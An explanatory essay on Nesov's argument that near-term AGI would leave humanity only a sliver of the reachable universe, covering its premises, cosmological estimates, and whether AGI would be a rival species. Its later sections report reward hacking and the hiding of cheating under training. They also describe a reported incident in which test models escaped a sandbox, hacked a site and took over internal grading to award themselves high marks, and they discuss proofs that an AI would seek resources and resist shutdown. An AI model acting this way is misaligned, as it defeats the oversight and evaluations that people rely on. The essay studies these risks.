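# Would building AGI give away humanity's cosmic future? The argument and the question of control

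## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument is that anyone who builds artificial general intelligence in the near future creates a rival for the matter and energy of the reachable universe. The rival would probably end up with nearly all of it, and humanity would then lose almost all of its long-run future even if nobody died. The fullest statement of this claim is Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a post on the web forum LessWrong.

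Nesov's argument is about who gets the rest of the universe. He expects humans to survive advanced AI and perhaps to live very well. Most public argument about the technology concerns harm to people, such as lost jobs, new weapons, or at worst the death of everyone.

### Six terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI able to carry on technological development without essential human input. A system that could run a chip maker's research and build new factories for decades without human engineers would qualify. Nesov's definition is similar, and he adds that such systems could eventually create superintelligence. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) instead writes of "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that quickly learn to do well at any task that people, or groups of people, do well. Groups of people develop technology, so general-purpose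 AI would presumably count as AGI. But an AGI might not count as general-purpose AI, because it could keep industry advancing and still be bad at other work, such as nursing.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that outperformed the best physicists, generals and diplomats as easily as a chess program beats a world champion. AGI could arrive well before superintelligence. Nesov thinks the first AGIs would transform the world even if they were no smarter than the smartest people, because they would think faster, combine what many copies had learned into one mind, and copy themselves using very few resources.

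Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims match the interests of the people it affects. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning. An aligned robot would want its owner to have coffee, rather than wanting coffee itself. Russell separately defines the control problem as keeping systems of arbitrarily high intelligence strictly under human control. An AI could be well aligned but beyond anyone's control, or obedient to someone with terrible aims. Minimal alignment means that AIs care about humanity just enough to preserve it when doing so takes very little effort and few resources, much as a builder with no interest in birds might still move a nest out of the way of the digger.

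The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It includes the sunlight that now misses every planet, but not galaxies that the expansion of the universe has already carried out of reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 of "humanity's cosmic endowment", a phrase that implies humanity owns it. Nesov believes humanity is about to lose that ownership.

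Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean the minds and institutions that develop out of present human civilisation and that this civilisation would itself endorse on reflection. This includes digital minds that our descendants chose to create and recognised as their heirs, even if no biological humans remained, but excludes an AI civilisation that had pushed humans aside to pursue ends they would reject. The argument therefore does not depend on biology, and a universe full of machines could be either a triumph for humanity or a total loss.

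Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but never again have a decisive say over the long-run future. For example, humanity might be healthy, rich and peaceful but live around one star, with a share of resources that it can never increase. Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, whereas Nesov treats the two as separate, so a probability of "disempowerment" from one writer is not directly comparable with a probability from the other.

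### Nesov's post

Nesov opens by predicting that if frontier AI development continues on its current path and soon leads to AGI, humans will likely survive and live as well as a relatively small stock of resources allows, but get no more than that. This would require only that the AIs care slightly about human welfare. He thinks catastrophe and a larger human share of resources are both still possible, but that both depend on what happens in the transitional period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

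He then addresses the worry that AIs will treat humans as humans have treated animals. He writes that species die out when preserving them is too burdensome, because people may not notice the damage they do, may fail to coordinate, or may have to put up with damage from the species itself. Farm animals suffer for a different reason, as a by-product of people extracting value from them. He argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would not make them suffer by extracting value from them, and its enormous advantage would let it preserve them with little effort. All of this depends on minimal alignment, which Nesov thinks might come from training on human writing or from half-successful attempts to give AIs good values. He compares humanity to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If one already existed, and sparing it took almost no effort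 and carried no risk, people would probably not want to let it die. If the AIs also prevented their own values from drifting, their regard for humanity would last indefinitely.

Superintelligence might threaten the first AGIs as well as humans, since nobody would yet know how to align it with the weaker minds that already exist, a problem Nesov calls superalignment. As AGIs become more capable and saner than people, influential factions among them might therefore impose a pause that delays superintelligence for decades after it becomes technically possible. Humans and AGIs could come into conflict during those decades. The AGIs would have the advantage, and people would also keep handing control to them voluntarily. Nesov allows that superalignment may instead prove easy, in which case AGIs would soon build a superintelligence aligned with humanity's interests or with their own. A reckless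 company may also build one before anybody has organised a pause.

Nesov argues that people living on a small allotment would lack the matter they need to last longer and grow further. In the long run, only the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe constrain a superintelligence; goods and services do not. If it keeps humans at all, it can give them the best existence their resources permit, and it need not dictate their choices. Nesov compares this to physics, which governs every atom of a human body without coercing anyone. But a given quantity of matter supports only so much computation, so people confined to a small share of the endowment could never grow into minds on the scale of the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and usable energy runs short everywhere, their civilisation would have to shrink or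 stop.

Nesov then argues that humanity is giving the endowment away. The reachable universe holds about 4 billion galaxies, by an estimate he takes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, and humanity is the only known candidate to claim them. If aliens exist, Earth's expansion would meet theirs at a remote border, probably after both sides had reached the limits of technology, so neither would have better technology. AGI would be another claimant, starting from Earth. It would not help against the aliens either, because a mature expansion from Earth would have the same capabilities whatever position humans held in it.

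At the end of the post, Nesov says he thinks most arguments about when to build AGI use the wrong timescale. He says humanity could accept its sliver of the cosmic future within 10 years, or it could wait, perhaps begin an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence) in 1,000 years, and keep much more. Some fear that another disaster would strike during the wait. He replies that humans create nearly all such dangers, and that a world able to enforce a pause on AGI could probably prevent them too. He is also dismissive of putting people alive today, who may want AGI soon for their health and lifespan, ahead of the entire future. He adds that few of them sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, which he takes as a sign that hardly anyone holds this position seriously.

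### Forerunners

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every year of delay in settling space forgoes an immense number of worthwhile lives, but that raising the chance of ever settling it matters far more than speed. Russell presents a rival argument, the "gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow" (quoted in a Cato Institute review).

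Neither Bostrom nor Russell makes Nesov's argument. Bostrom's title refers to what is lost through delay, though *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry for the effective altruism community, notes that later authors often use the phrase for expansion that fails or goes wrong. In Nesov's forecast, AIs carry out the expansion, which need not be late or incomplete, and the loss concerns whose purposes the galaxies then serve. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among more intelligent machines, and his question does not depend on what happens to distant galaxies.

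Other writers have also compared AGI to a new species. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the gorilla problem alongside the "second species argument" that Richard Ngo published in 2020. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, includes several of the same steps: AGI adds a new species of intelligence to Earth, people give it control or it takes control, and it leads to a superintelligence that nobody can command. Aguirre fears the end of a human-run world but doesn't estimate how many galaxies are at stake.

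### The seven premises

Nesov does not set his case out in numbered steps. It comes to seven premises and a conclusion.

1. The cosmic endowment is vast and finite, and nobody else that we know of has claimed it.
2. AGI would be a rival claimant. AIs would want matter and energy for ends of their own, and whatever they used would be lost to the future of humanity.
3. Humans would lose control to AGI, by seizure, by deliberate handover or by slow replacement.
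4. The loss would be chosen and permanent. People could decline to build AGI, but having built it and lost control they could not win control back.
5. The AIs would leave humans little or nothing of the endowment.
6. A small share is a grave loss even if everyone lives well on it.
7. Waiting costs little, measured against what humanity stands to keep.

Conclusion: building AGI soon gives up almost everything for little in return.

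The words "gives up almost everything" depend on all of premises 1 to 5. If the endowment were unlimited, there would be nothing to compete for. If AIs had no ends of their own, or if humans stayed in charge of them, AGI would be a means of collecting the endowment for humanity. If people could reverse a loss of control after a few centuries, the loss would matter very little in a future of billions of years. And if AIs were generous enough to hand over half the galaxies, humanity would be richer than it could ever have expected to be. The word "chosen" in premise 4 is needed for a different reason. Without it, the forecast would still hold, but the loss would be a misfortune, like an asteroid strike, rather than something humanity gave away.

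Premise 5 covers both "little" and "nothing", and the difference affects whether Nesov needs to assume minimal alignment. In the discussion under his post, he calls it a necessary premise. It is necessary for his forecast that humanity survives on a small share, since AIs indifferent to humanity would have no reason to spare it. But the conclusion about the endowment holds without that premise, because indifferent AIs would take everything.

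Premise 6 therefore matters only to the extent that humans survive. Someone who thinks a few billion happy people around one star already have everything worth having can accept premises 1 to 5 and remain unconcerned. Premise 7 supports the second half of the conclusion, "for little in return". A reader could accept the other six premises and still want AGI soon, either because they think another disaster is likely to end humanity during the wait or because they think the lives of people alive now matter more than anything that comes after them.

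Doubts about premises 1 to 5 compound, because all five have to be true. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. On these made-up figures the loss is less likely than not, but a one-in-three chance of losing nearly everything is still a very serious risk, so mild scepticism about several premises is not enough to dismiss the argument.

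### Four outcomes

Discussions of AI risk often run together four outcomes that differ in who decides and in how much humanity keeps.

| Outcome | Do humans survive? | Who decides the long-run future? | Humanity's part of the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | AIs, if any remain | None |
| Small share | Yes | AIs | A tiny fraction |
| Shared power | Yes | Humans and AIs, each with real weight | Open to bargaining, possibly large |
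| Human control of most of the endowment | Yes | Humans, or AIs acting for them | Most of it |

Permanent disempowerment, in Nesov's sense, is the outcome in which humans get only a small share of the endowment. Premise 5 is true if humans get a small share or go extinct, and false if they control most of the endowment. If humans share power, premise 3 is at least partly false, because they have kept some control.

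The word "survive" causes much of the confusion. "Humanity will survive AI" and "humanity will never again decide anything important" sound like opposite predictions, but both would be true if people lived on a small share of resources allotted to them. The term "AI takeover" is also confusing, because it describes how people might lose control and not what happens to them afterwards. AIs that seized power could exterminate people or leave them a small allotment, and people could end up with the same allotment by gradually losing influence, without any seizure. Human control could therefore be unlikely even if the probability of a takeover is low.

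The line between extinction and a small share is less sharp than it looks in the table. Nesov concedes that a stingy enough superintelligence might let everyone now living die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He counts that as preserving the future of humanity, though people alive today might not.

Nesov assumes that if humanity lasts, it will live under superintelligent governance, whether AIs took over or people solved superalignment. Human control therefore doesn't require people to do the governing. It differs from a small share in how much of the universe the governance devotes to humanity. In the same discussion, Nesov roughly estimates a 20% chance of extinction and a 2% chance that humanity captures a significant part of the endowment, which leaves most of the remaining probability to the small share.

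## The size of the cosmic endowment and the price of a small share

Nesov's figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies assumes that probes leave today at 99% of the speed of light. Slower probes would reach far fewer, and a newer galaxy count makes the figure several times larger. His argument depends less on the total than on two extremely small fractions of the endowment: what humanity would forfeit by waiting, and what AIs would give up by leaving humans alive.

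### Why the reachable universe has an edge

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, but everything outside the group is receding. A ray of light that leaves Earth today will keep passing galaxies for billions of years, but it will take longer and longer to reach the next one because the gaps ahead keep widening. Some galaxies are so far away that the light will never reach them.

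The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by galaxies' current distances, and calls everything within it the affectable universe. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, explains that only a universe with accelerating expansion has one. We can see much farther, to about 46.4 billion light years, because the oldest light set out when everything was closer together. The affectable universe therefore holds less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe ((16.5/46.4)³ is about 0.045). Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field images have already crossed the horizon.

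Light sent from Earth can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because it also gains speed relative to Earth as it crosses expanding space. Ord points out that the limit of our reach is therefore farther than the 14.4 billion light years people often give, which is the distance beyond which galaxies recede faster than light.

This assumes the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density forever. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Constant density means w = −1, and the measurements Ord relies on put w within about 10% of −1. Any value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave a finite number of galaxies in reach. Above −1/3 there would be no such limit, but Ord suspects that most matter would decay before anyone arrived to use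 it, and that other civilisations would eventually block expansion in every direction. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so the endowment could be used only for a limited time. Premise 1, that the endowment is finite, is therefore probably true for any of these values.

### Counting galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) use a human project as a worked example to show how easily aliens could have reached Earth by now, not to estimate humanity's inheritance. Machines take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work takes only about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire self-copying probes directly at every reachable galaxy, where they build more probes from local material. If the self-copying part weighs 30 grams, no version of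 the plan needs more than about six hours of the swarm's power. If it weighs 500 tons, the heaviest they consider, the launch could take 11,400 years.

The number of galaxies depends heavily on launch speed.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

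These figures are for probes launched today with a single push at the start. The probes then coast, and the expansion of space slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord notes that a ship could keep a nearly constant average speed by stopping along the way and accelerating again. At half the speed of light, this would roughly double the distance it could travel and so multiply the number of reachable galaxies by about eight.

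Ord counts 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to about 20 billion. His sphere extends as far as light can go, 16.5 billion light years compared with Armstrong and Sandberg's 13.3 billion, which nearly doubles the volume. He also uses a later estimate of the density of galaxies, a little over twice theirs. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only "bright" galaxies, and many of the extra ones may be small and faint, so the higher count does not mean that five times as much matter is available.

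The fastest probes are also the most doubtful. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per galaxy so that one gets through. They count dust among the weakest points of their design. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as much dust, the number needed for the most distant targets would rise from about 30 to more than 700 trillion, and they concede that even leaving the Local Group would be problematic. But the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would still be a vast resource by any present standard, and AIs could take nearly all of that too.

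Ord estimates that his larger sphere contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. How much of the matter anyone could use is very uncertain, because about 98% of it is either dark matter or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, cites estimates from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that all this might support at least 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people count. Dividing the first number by Ord's star count gives between a trillion and 100 trillion human lives per star. This is crude, since the two estimates rest on different assumptions, but it indicates how many lives a small share might support. Humanity confined to one star could have an enormous future and still have only about one part in 10²² of the total.

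### The cost of delay

The affectable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the fraction of volume lost each year is three times 1 in 16.5 billion, or about 1 in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to 1 in 5 billion and estimates the loss at about three galaxies a year. This is an average, because whole groups and clusters drop out of reach together.

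In a comment under his post, Nesov says that delay loses a galaxy "every few years". Applied to Nesov's total of 4 billion galaxies, Ord's rate comes to about 0.8 galaxies a year, or one every 15 months. Ord finds that the proportional loss is nearly the same for slower ships. If so, probes launched at 80% of light speed would lose a galaxy about every six and a half years, and those launched at 50% would lose one about every 43 years. Nesov's phrase fits speeds between 80% and 99%. On the highest estimate of the total, his rate is too low by a factor of roughly ten, which makes no difference to his argument.

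| Delay | Fraction of the endowment lost | Galaxies lost, of Ord's 20 billion | Galaxies lost, of Nesov's 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 3,000 | 800 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million | 800,000 |

Three thousand galaxies is a huge loss in absolute terms but only 0.00002% of the total. Ord estimates that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. The loss would take about 50 million years to reach 1% and a billion years to reach 20%. The Local Group would be cut off completely only after some 150 billion years.

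Waiting also wastes starlight, because a civilisation cannot collect light that stars have already emitted. But stars convert less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives, whereas dropping matter into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light. The lost starlight would therefore matter little to a civilisation that mastered this or something comparable. It would matter more to one that depended on starlight alone, though the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years.

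### The price of sparing humans

Suppose AIs surround the Sun with collectors and leave a gap so that daylight still reaches Earth. Earth blocks a disc of light with the planet's own radius, R. The Sun's output spreads over a sphere whose radius is d, the distance between the two. The fraction that Earth intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

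This is about one part in 2.2 billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the same figure for the share of the Sun's energy that a superintelligence would give up by leaving the gap. He adds that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that Earth receives. Most of the sunlight passing through the gap would warm the oceans and sustain the forests.

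About 10²² stars are in reach, so Earth's sunlight is a far smaller share of the endowment than of the Sun's output, roughly one part in 10³¹ or 10³². Doing without it would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch by only about ten millionths of a second.

Most of what AIs would lose by sparing humanity comes from slowing down. A rapid build-up of industry would presumably start on Earth, where the factories are, and at full speed it might boil the oceans or consume the living world for energy and materials. To keep Earth fit for people, AIs would have to build more slowly or take more care about where they built. That would delay every later step, including the launch of the probes, and so the whole expansion. They would lose a sliver of every galaxy to this delay, compared with a sliver of one star to a gap in the collectors. Ord estimates that each second of delay loses thousands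 of stars, so AIs would lose less by leaving humanity the entire Sun than by waiting a thousandth of a second.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put numbers on this in a comment under Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of extra resources. He thought keeping Earth livable would slow the AIs by "more like a month than a year", or by hours or days if AI capabilities take off much more suddenly. Soares had mentioned that an AI could also gain energy by burning the biosphere. He said from memory, without rechecking, that a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Over the whole planet, that equals the Sun's output in less than half a thousandth of a second, which Christiano called a rounding error compared with the slowdown.

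Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well below a billionth of all the resources the AIs will ever have. People might have to live in shelters while industry ruined the planet. Preserving Earth itself would use more, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as uploads (minds that run on computers) would use the least, which he estimates at about a trillionth or possibly less.

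These guesses can be checked against the rate of loss from delay. At 1 part in 5 billion a year, five years of delay loses a billionth of the endowment, and just under two days loses a trillionth.

| What the AIs preserve | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| People as uploads only | About 1 in a trillion, possibly less | About 2 days, if delay were the whole cost |
| People with living bodies | Well under 1 in a billion | Probably under a month, very likely under a year |
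| Earth's environment | Probably under 1 in a billion | Under 5 years, if delay were the whole cost |

A month's delay loses 1 part in 60 billion of the cosmic endowment, which is within Christiano's range, and a full year loses 1 part in 5 billion. The astronomy therefore supports the conversion from time to resources, but not the guess of a month, which depends on how fast AI-run industry would grow and how much of Earth it would spoil. Still, the guess would have to be badly wrong to make the loss large, since even if saving humans took a century, the loss would be only 1 part in 50 million.

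Humans would receive hardly any of what the AIs would give up to save them. People living around one star would have about one part in 10²² of the endowment, while the AIs would lose about a hundred billion times as much by slowing down for a month on their behalf. On Nesov's total, a galaxy is one part in 4 billion of the endowment. AIs that had delayed their expansion by 15 months to save humanity could have given it the Milky Way by giving up about the same amount again. The Milky Way might be worth more than an average galaxy to its first occupants, since they can use it soonest, but the size of the loss does not by itself explain why humanity's share should be as small as a single star.

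All these estimates are for patient AIs that act together. An AI that strongly preferred earlier results would consider losing a month a much greater loss, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Rivalry among AIs could also increase the loss. Christiano points out that getting ahead by a few days gains AIs almost nothing as a group, but could win one of them a much larger share at the others' expense. During such a race, an AI that spared humans could lose most of what it hoped to own. The estimates also don't show whether AIs would accept even a small loss, which depends on their motives.

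### Other claimants in the sky

The rest of premise 1 is that nobody else, as far as we know, has claimed the endowment. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to find how many galaxies could have sent probes to ours by now. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed could have reached the Milky Way from about 1.9 million galaxies if they had set out a billion years ago, and from 388 million if they had set out 5 billion years ago. By one estimate they cite, three-quarters of the stars in our galaxy that might have planets with complex life are older than the Sun, so other civilisations have had plenty of time, but we have found no sign of any.

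Seeing no expanding civilisations is weaker evidence that they are extremely rare than it may seem. Armstrong and Sandberg allow that colonisers could easily hide, or that their probes are already here with orders to stay quiet. Ord also shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would be halfway to Earth before anyone here could detect it. The warning time shrinks towards zero as the expansion speed approaches the speed of light.

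Aliens could take part of the endowment without coming near Earth. A civilisation setting out today from up to 33 billion light years away, twice the radius of the affectable universe, could reach some places that humanity could also reach. A sphere of that radius has eight times the volume of the affectable universe, so on Ord's count it contains some 160 billion galaxies, any of which might be home to a competitor. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping that reduces the question to the rate at which galaxies become occupied, the speed at which occupation spreads, and the date at which it began. Nobody knows the rate or the starting date, so nobody can say what share aliens will leave.

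The presence of aliens may not matter much to Nesov's argument. He thinks humanity could claim a nontrivial part of the reachable universe even if aliens are common, and he mentions that neighbours might also agree to give up territory or govern it jointly. If aliens took 90% of his 4 billion galaxies, 400 million would remain. AIs from Earth could still deprive humanity of nearly all of them. Humanity would then lose a tenth as many galaxies as it would without aliens, but the same fraction of those available to it.

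Competition with other civilizations might instead seem to be a reason to build AGI quickly, so that Earth's side could claim territory first. Nesov's point is that both sides would have mature technology by the time they met, which would be equally true if humans waited 1,000 years before expanding. But this doesn't account for the head start: Armstrong and Sandberg find a significant advantage in moving first, and AIs in charge of Earth might launch centuries before cautious humans did.

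The head start is worth very little. Suppose that aliens surround us on every side, that both civilisations expand at nearly the speed of light, and that their border would lie a billion light years from Earth if we launched today. Each year of delay would bring the border about half a light year closer and lose us three times 0.5 billionths of our territory, or 1.5 billionths. This is roughly eight times the rate of loss to cosmic expansion alone. On these assumptions, AIs that launched at once would win Earth's side 0.00015% more territory than humans who waited 1,000 years, and the AIs would keep nearly all of that side's territory.

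## Whether AGI would be a rival species

Unlike any aliens, AGI would start from Earth. Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, calls it a "rival species". The phrase implies that AIs would be a distinct population that can sustain itself, that they would have their own aims, and that those aims would need the same matter as human aims. Premise 2 is true only if all three claims are. Sheepdogs, for example, are a distinct population with their own wants, but they are not our rivals, because what they want takes very little from people.

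Two researchers who used the comparison in 2026 meant different things by it. Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he concluded that humanity has created a second species, more numerous and more intelligent than people, and that conflict between the two will probably intensify. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* includes a September post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. He wrote that even if companies manage to control superintelligence, they will have created "a new artificial species" that obeys a tiny handful of people. Christiano's species pursues its own goals, but Kokotajlo's would pursue only its owners' goals,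 so a few humans would decide what happens to the galaxies. That might be terrible, but humanity would not have lost them to a rival species.

### A population that sustains itself

Russell's gorilla problem is the possibility that humans will come to depend on AIs as gorillas now depend on humans. Humans gained this position through a modest advantage in intelligence, which let each generation build on the previous one's technology.

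The comparison with gorillas is about power and does not by itself show that AIs would want anything. Ngo's "second species" argument of 2020 adds the conditions that AIs be much more intelligent than humans, act as autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and have goals that conflict with ours. Ngo argues that such AIs would control the future in our place.

The advantages in speed, pooled learning and copying that Nesov expects of the first AGIs could be very large. A mind running at fifty times human speed would get through a year's thinking in about a week. If a thousand copies each spent a month in a different factory and pooled what they learned, one mind could have 83 years of experience. Raising and training a human surgeon takes decades, but copying an AI surgeon would be enough to produce another. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) adds that an AGI could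 open a cryptocurrency wallet, earn money and rent servers on which to run more copies. The article compares AGI to the cane toad and the zebra mussel, invasive species that proved very hard to remove once they had spread.

Christiano said in his second lecture that if progress continues as it has since 2018, within four years the world could have billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Others expect a much longer wait. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

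One objection is that people design AIs, own them and pay for their electricity. Unlike cane toads, which feed themselves, a population of AIs would vanish if its owners stopped buying power and chips. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. They expect its effects to arrive over decades, because firms and institutions adopt new methods slowly, and they expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

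This is a serious forecast about the coming decades, but it does little to weaken premise 2. An AGI can, by definition, make chips and build power stations without people. If AI always needs people to keep it running, AGI in this sense does not exist yet, and we can't infer from that what it would be like if it did. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that institutions would keep even such a system under control. It would then be a population able to sustain itself but not allowed to, and whether institutions could enforce that restriction is a question about premise 3.

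Ownership also gives less control over software than over a machine in a factory. A company controls the copies on its own servers, but not copies that someone has stolen or that it has released to the public. AI Frontiers reports that removing the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, cost about $200 in server time. Whoever does this to an AGI can give it aims other than those its designers chose.

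In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI can remain a tool, but he thinks it will only do so if people choose to keep it one. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and recommends building systems that never combine all three. A program that designs proteins may outdo every biologist at that task, but it has no need to own money or property. He thinks a system with all three qualities would become a "replacement species" if development continued.

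### Aims of their own

Software that does what its owner asks has no aims of its own in the relevant sense. An AI would have them if it steered towards outcomes that neither its makers nor its users had asked for, and kept doing so when they tried to stop it, whether or not it was conscious. Christiano admits in the first of his lectures, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that it is peculiar to expect this behaviour from programs that people wrote to do what they wanted.

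His explanation is that developers no longer write a system's behaviour directly. They use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries many actions and those that earn a high score become more likely. Developers want good work but reward a high score, which a system can often get by cheating. If they penalise the cheating they catch, the system may learn to hide it. Christiano warned in September that such training could in theory motivate AIs to seek power and resources and to undermine human control, as reported in Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*.

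His main example is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing new models in an isolated environment, and the models found that cheating was the fastest way to finish their tasks. According to El Diario de Sonora's account of the lectures, they broke out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts code, to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high marks. Nobody had asked them to do any of this. The 80,000 Hours summary of the lectures compares the incident to a takeover attempt, but notes that the AIs did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

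The incident is good evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended, and that AIs will pursue those aims together against their owners' wishes. It is much weaker evidence about the long-run future. An AI can aim for a high mark on today's test without aiming to control a galaxy. It might come to seek that control if it aimed to protect its marks for all time and treated resources as a way to do so, but that is an extrapolation.

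However, most current AIs are pleasant to deal with most of the time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil consider a future in which AIs far exceed humans in number and cognitive power. They disagree about how well those AIs would treat people, and about how much the good behaviour of present systems tells us. An AI that behaves well while humans can still retrain it or switch it off could have very different aims later, but good behaviour is also what one would expect if training had worked.

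Aims might also change from one generation of AIs to the next. Nesov forecasts that AGIs may hold back superintelligence, on the assumption that they would want to protect their current values. A commenter on his post replies that many humans are attached to their current values, but that there is no reason to expect this of AIs, which might happily defer to smarter successors. If the commenter is right, the aims that end up governing the galaxies could be quite unlike those of the first AGIs, and checking the first AGIs carefully would offer little reassurance.

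### Aims that need the same matter

Even an AI with strange aims would be harmless to the endowment if it could satisfy them with a few warehouses of computers. The usual reason to expect it to want more is instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's 2012 version, certain things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resources are the standard example. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make paintings could both do more with another star's resources.

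Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, splits this argument into three steps. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Each step is harder to establish than the one before. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

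Several researchers have tried to prove that AIs would seek power, and Thorstad examines two of these attempts. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) imagine a universe divided into regions. An AI assigns a value to the state of each region and tries to maximise the sum. Suppose the state of one region can change the sum by at most c. If taking that region's resources would let the AI gain more than c elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes them. For example, if ruining the region would lower the sum by at most 100 units, the AI will plunder it for a gain of 150 elsewhere. If the AI is indifferent to the region, c is zero, and the AI will plunder it for any gain at all.

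They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The AI can burn an ordered bit in one region for a unit of energy, then use that energy to put a bit in order elsewhere. Even if the AI values the human region almost as much as another region, with weights of 99 and 100, it burns the human region's ordered bits as long as the other region has disordered bits left.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and argue that most goals favour keeping options open. By "most" they mean most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to outcomes. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the AI must stay on to reach the highest reward, so a patient AI resists shutdown in three-quarters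 of cases.

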